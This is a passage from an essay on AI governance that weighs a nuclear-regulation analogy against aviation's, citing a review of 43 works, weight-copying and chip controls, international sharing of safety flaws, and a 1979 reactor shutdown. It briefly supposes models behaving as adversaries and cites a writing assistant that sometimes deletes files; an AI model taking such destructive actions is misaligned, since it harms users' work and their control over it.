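People who expect models to behave like adversaries, or to help people build weapons, often prefer an analogy with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Their proposals include controlling the supply of advanced chips, as governments control nuclear materials, and deterring rival states from racing to build superintelligent AI. Under a nuclear template, the government would decide who could hold the most dangerous systems before any defect appeared.

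Acting before the first disaster is better than aviation's approach if a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. The FAA can learn from the first crash because the damage is limited. If a model could give a small group a working biological weapon, an order to withdraw the model after the weapon's first use would come too late. Amodei makes the same point when he compares future systems to weapons-usable nuclear materials.

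But model weights are much harder to guard than uranium. An inspector can weigh a store of uranium and discover that some is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could count every authorised copy and find nothing wrong. Chips are easier to count, so many proposals focus on them, but controlling chips does little about a model that already exists. Critics whom Hatz cites also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while people use AI throughout the economy. Licensing every holder is reasonable for a few research models, but it would be a drastic response to a writing assistant that sometimes deletes files.

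Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where two technologies differ. One of her examples is Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex technology was harder to share because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same problem could arise if the United States found a dangerous flaw that Chinese models probably shared. The FAA can tell a foreign authority exactly which part of an aircraft is cracking, but an American AI company might have to reveal how it trains its models, or how to exploit the flaw, before a Chinese developer could fix it.

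Within one country, nuclear safety regulation looks much more like aviation. In March 1979, two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours. Engineers had found an error in a computer program designers had used to calculate whether important pipes would survive an earthquake. No pipe had broken and nobody had attacked a reactor. The commission shut all five because their designers had relied on the same faulty calculation, and it made their owners analyse the pipes again and strengthen them where necessary before restarting.
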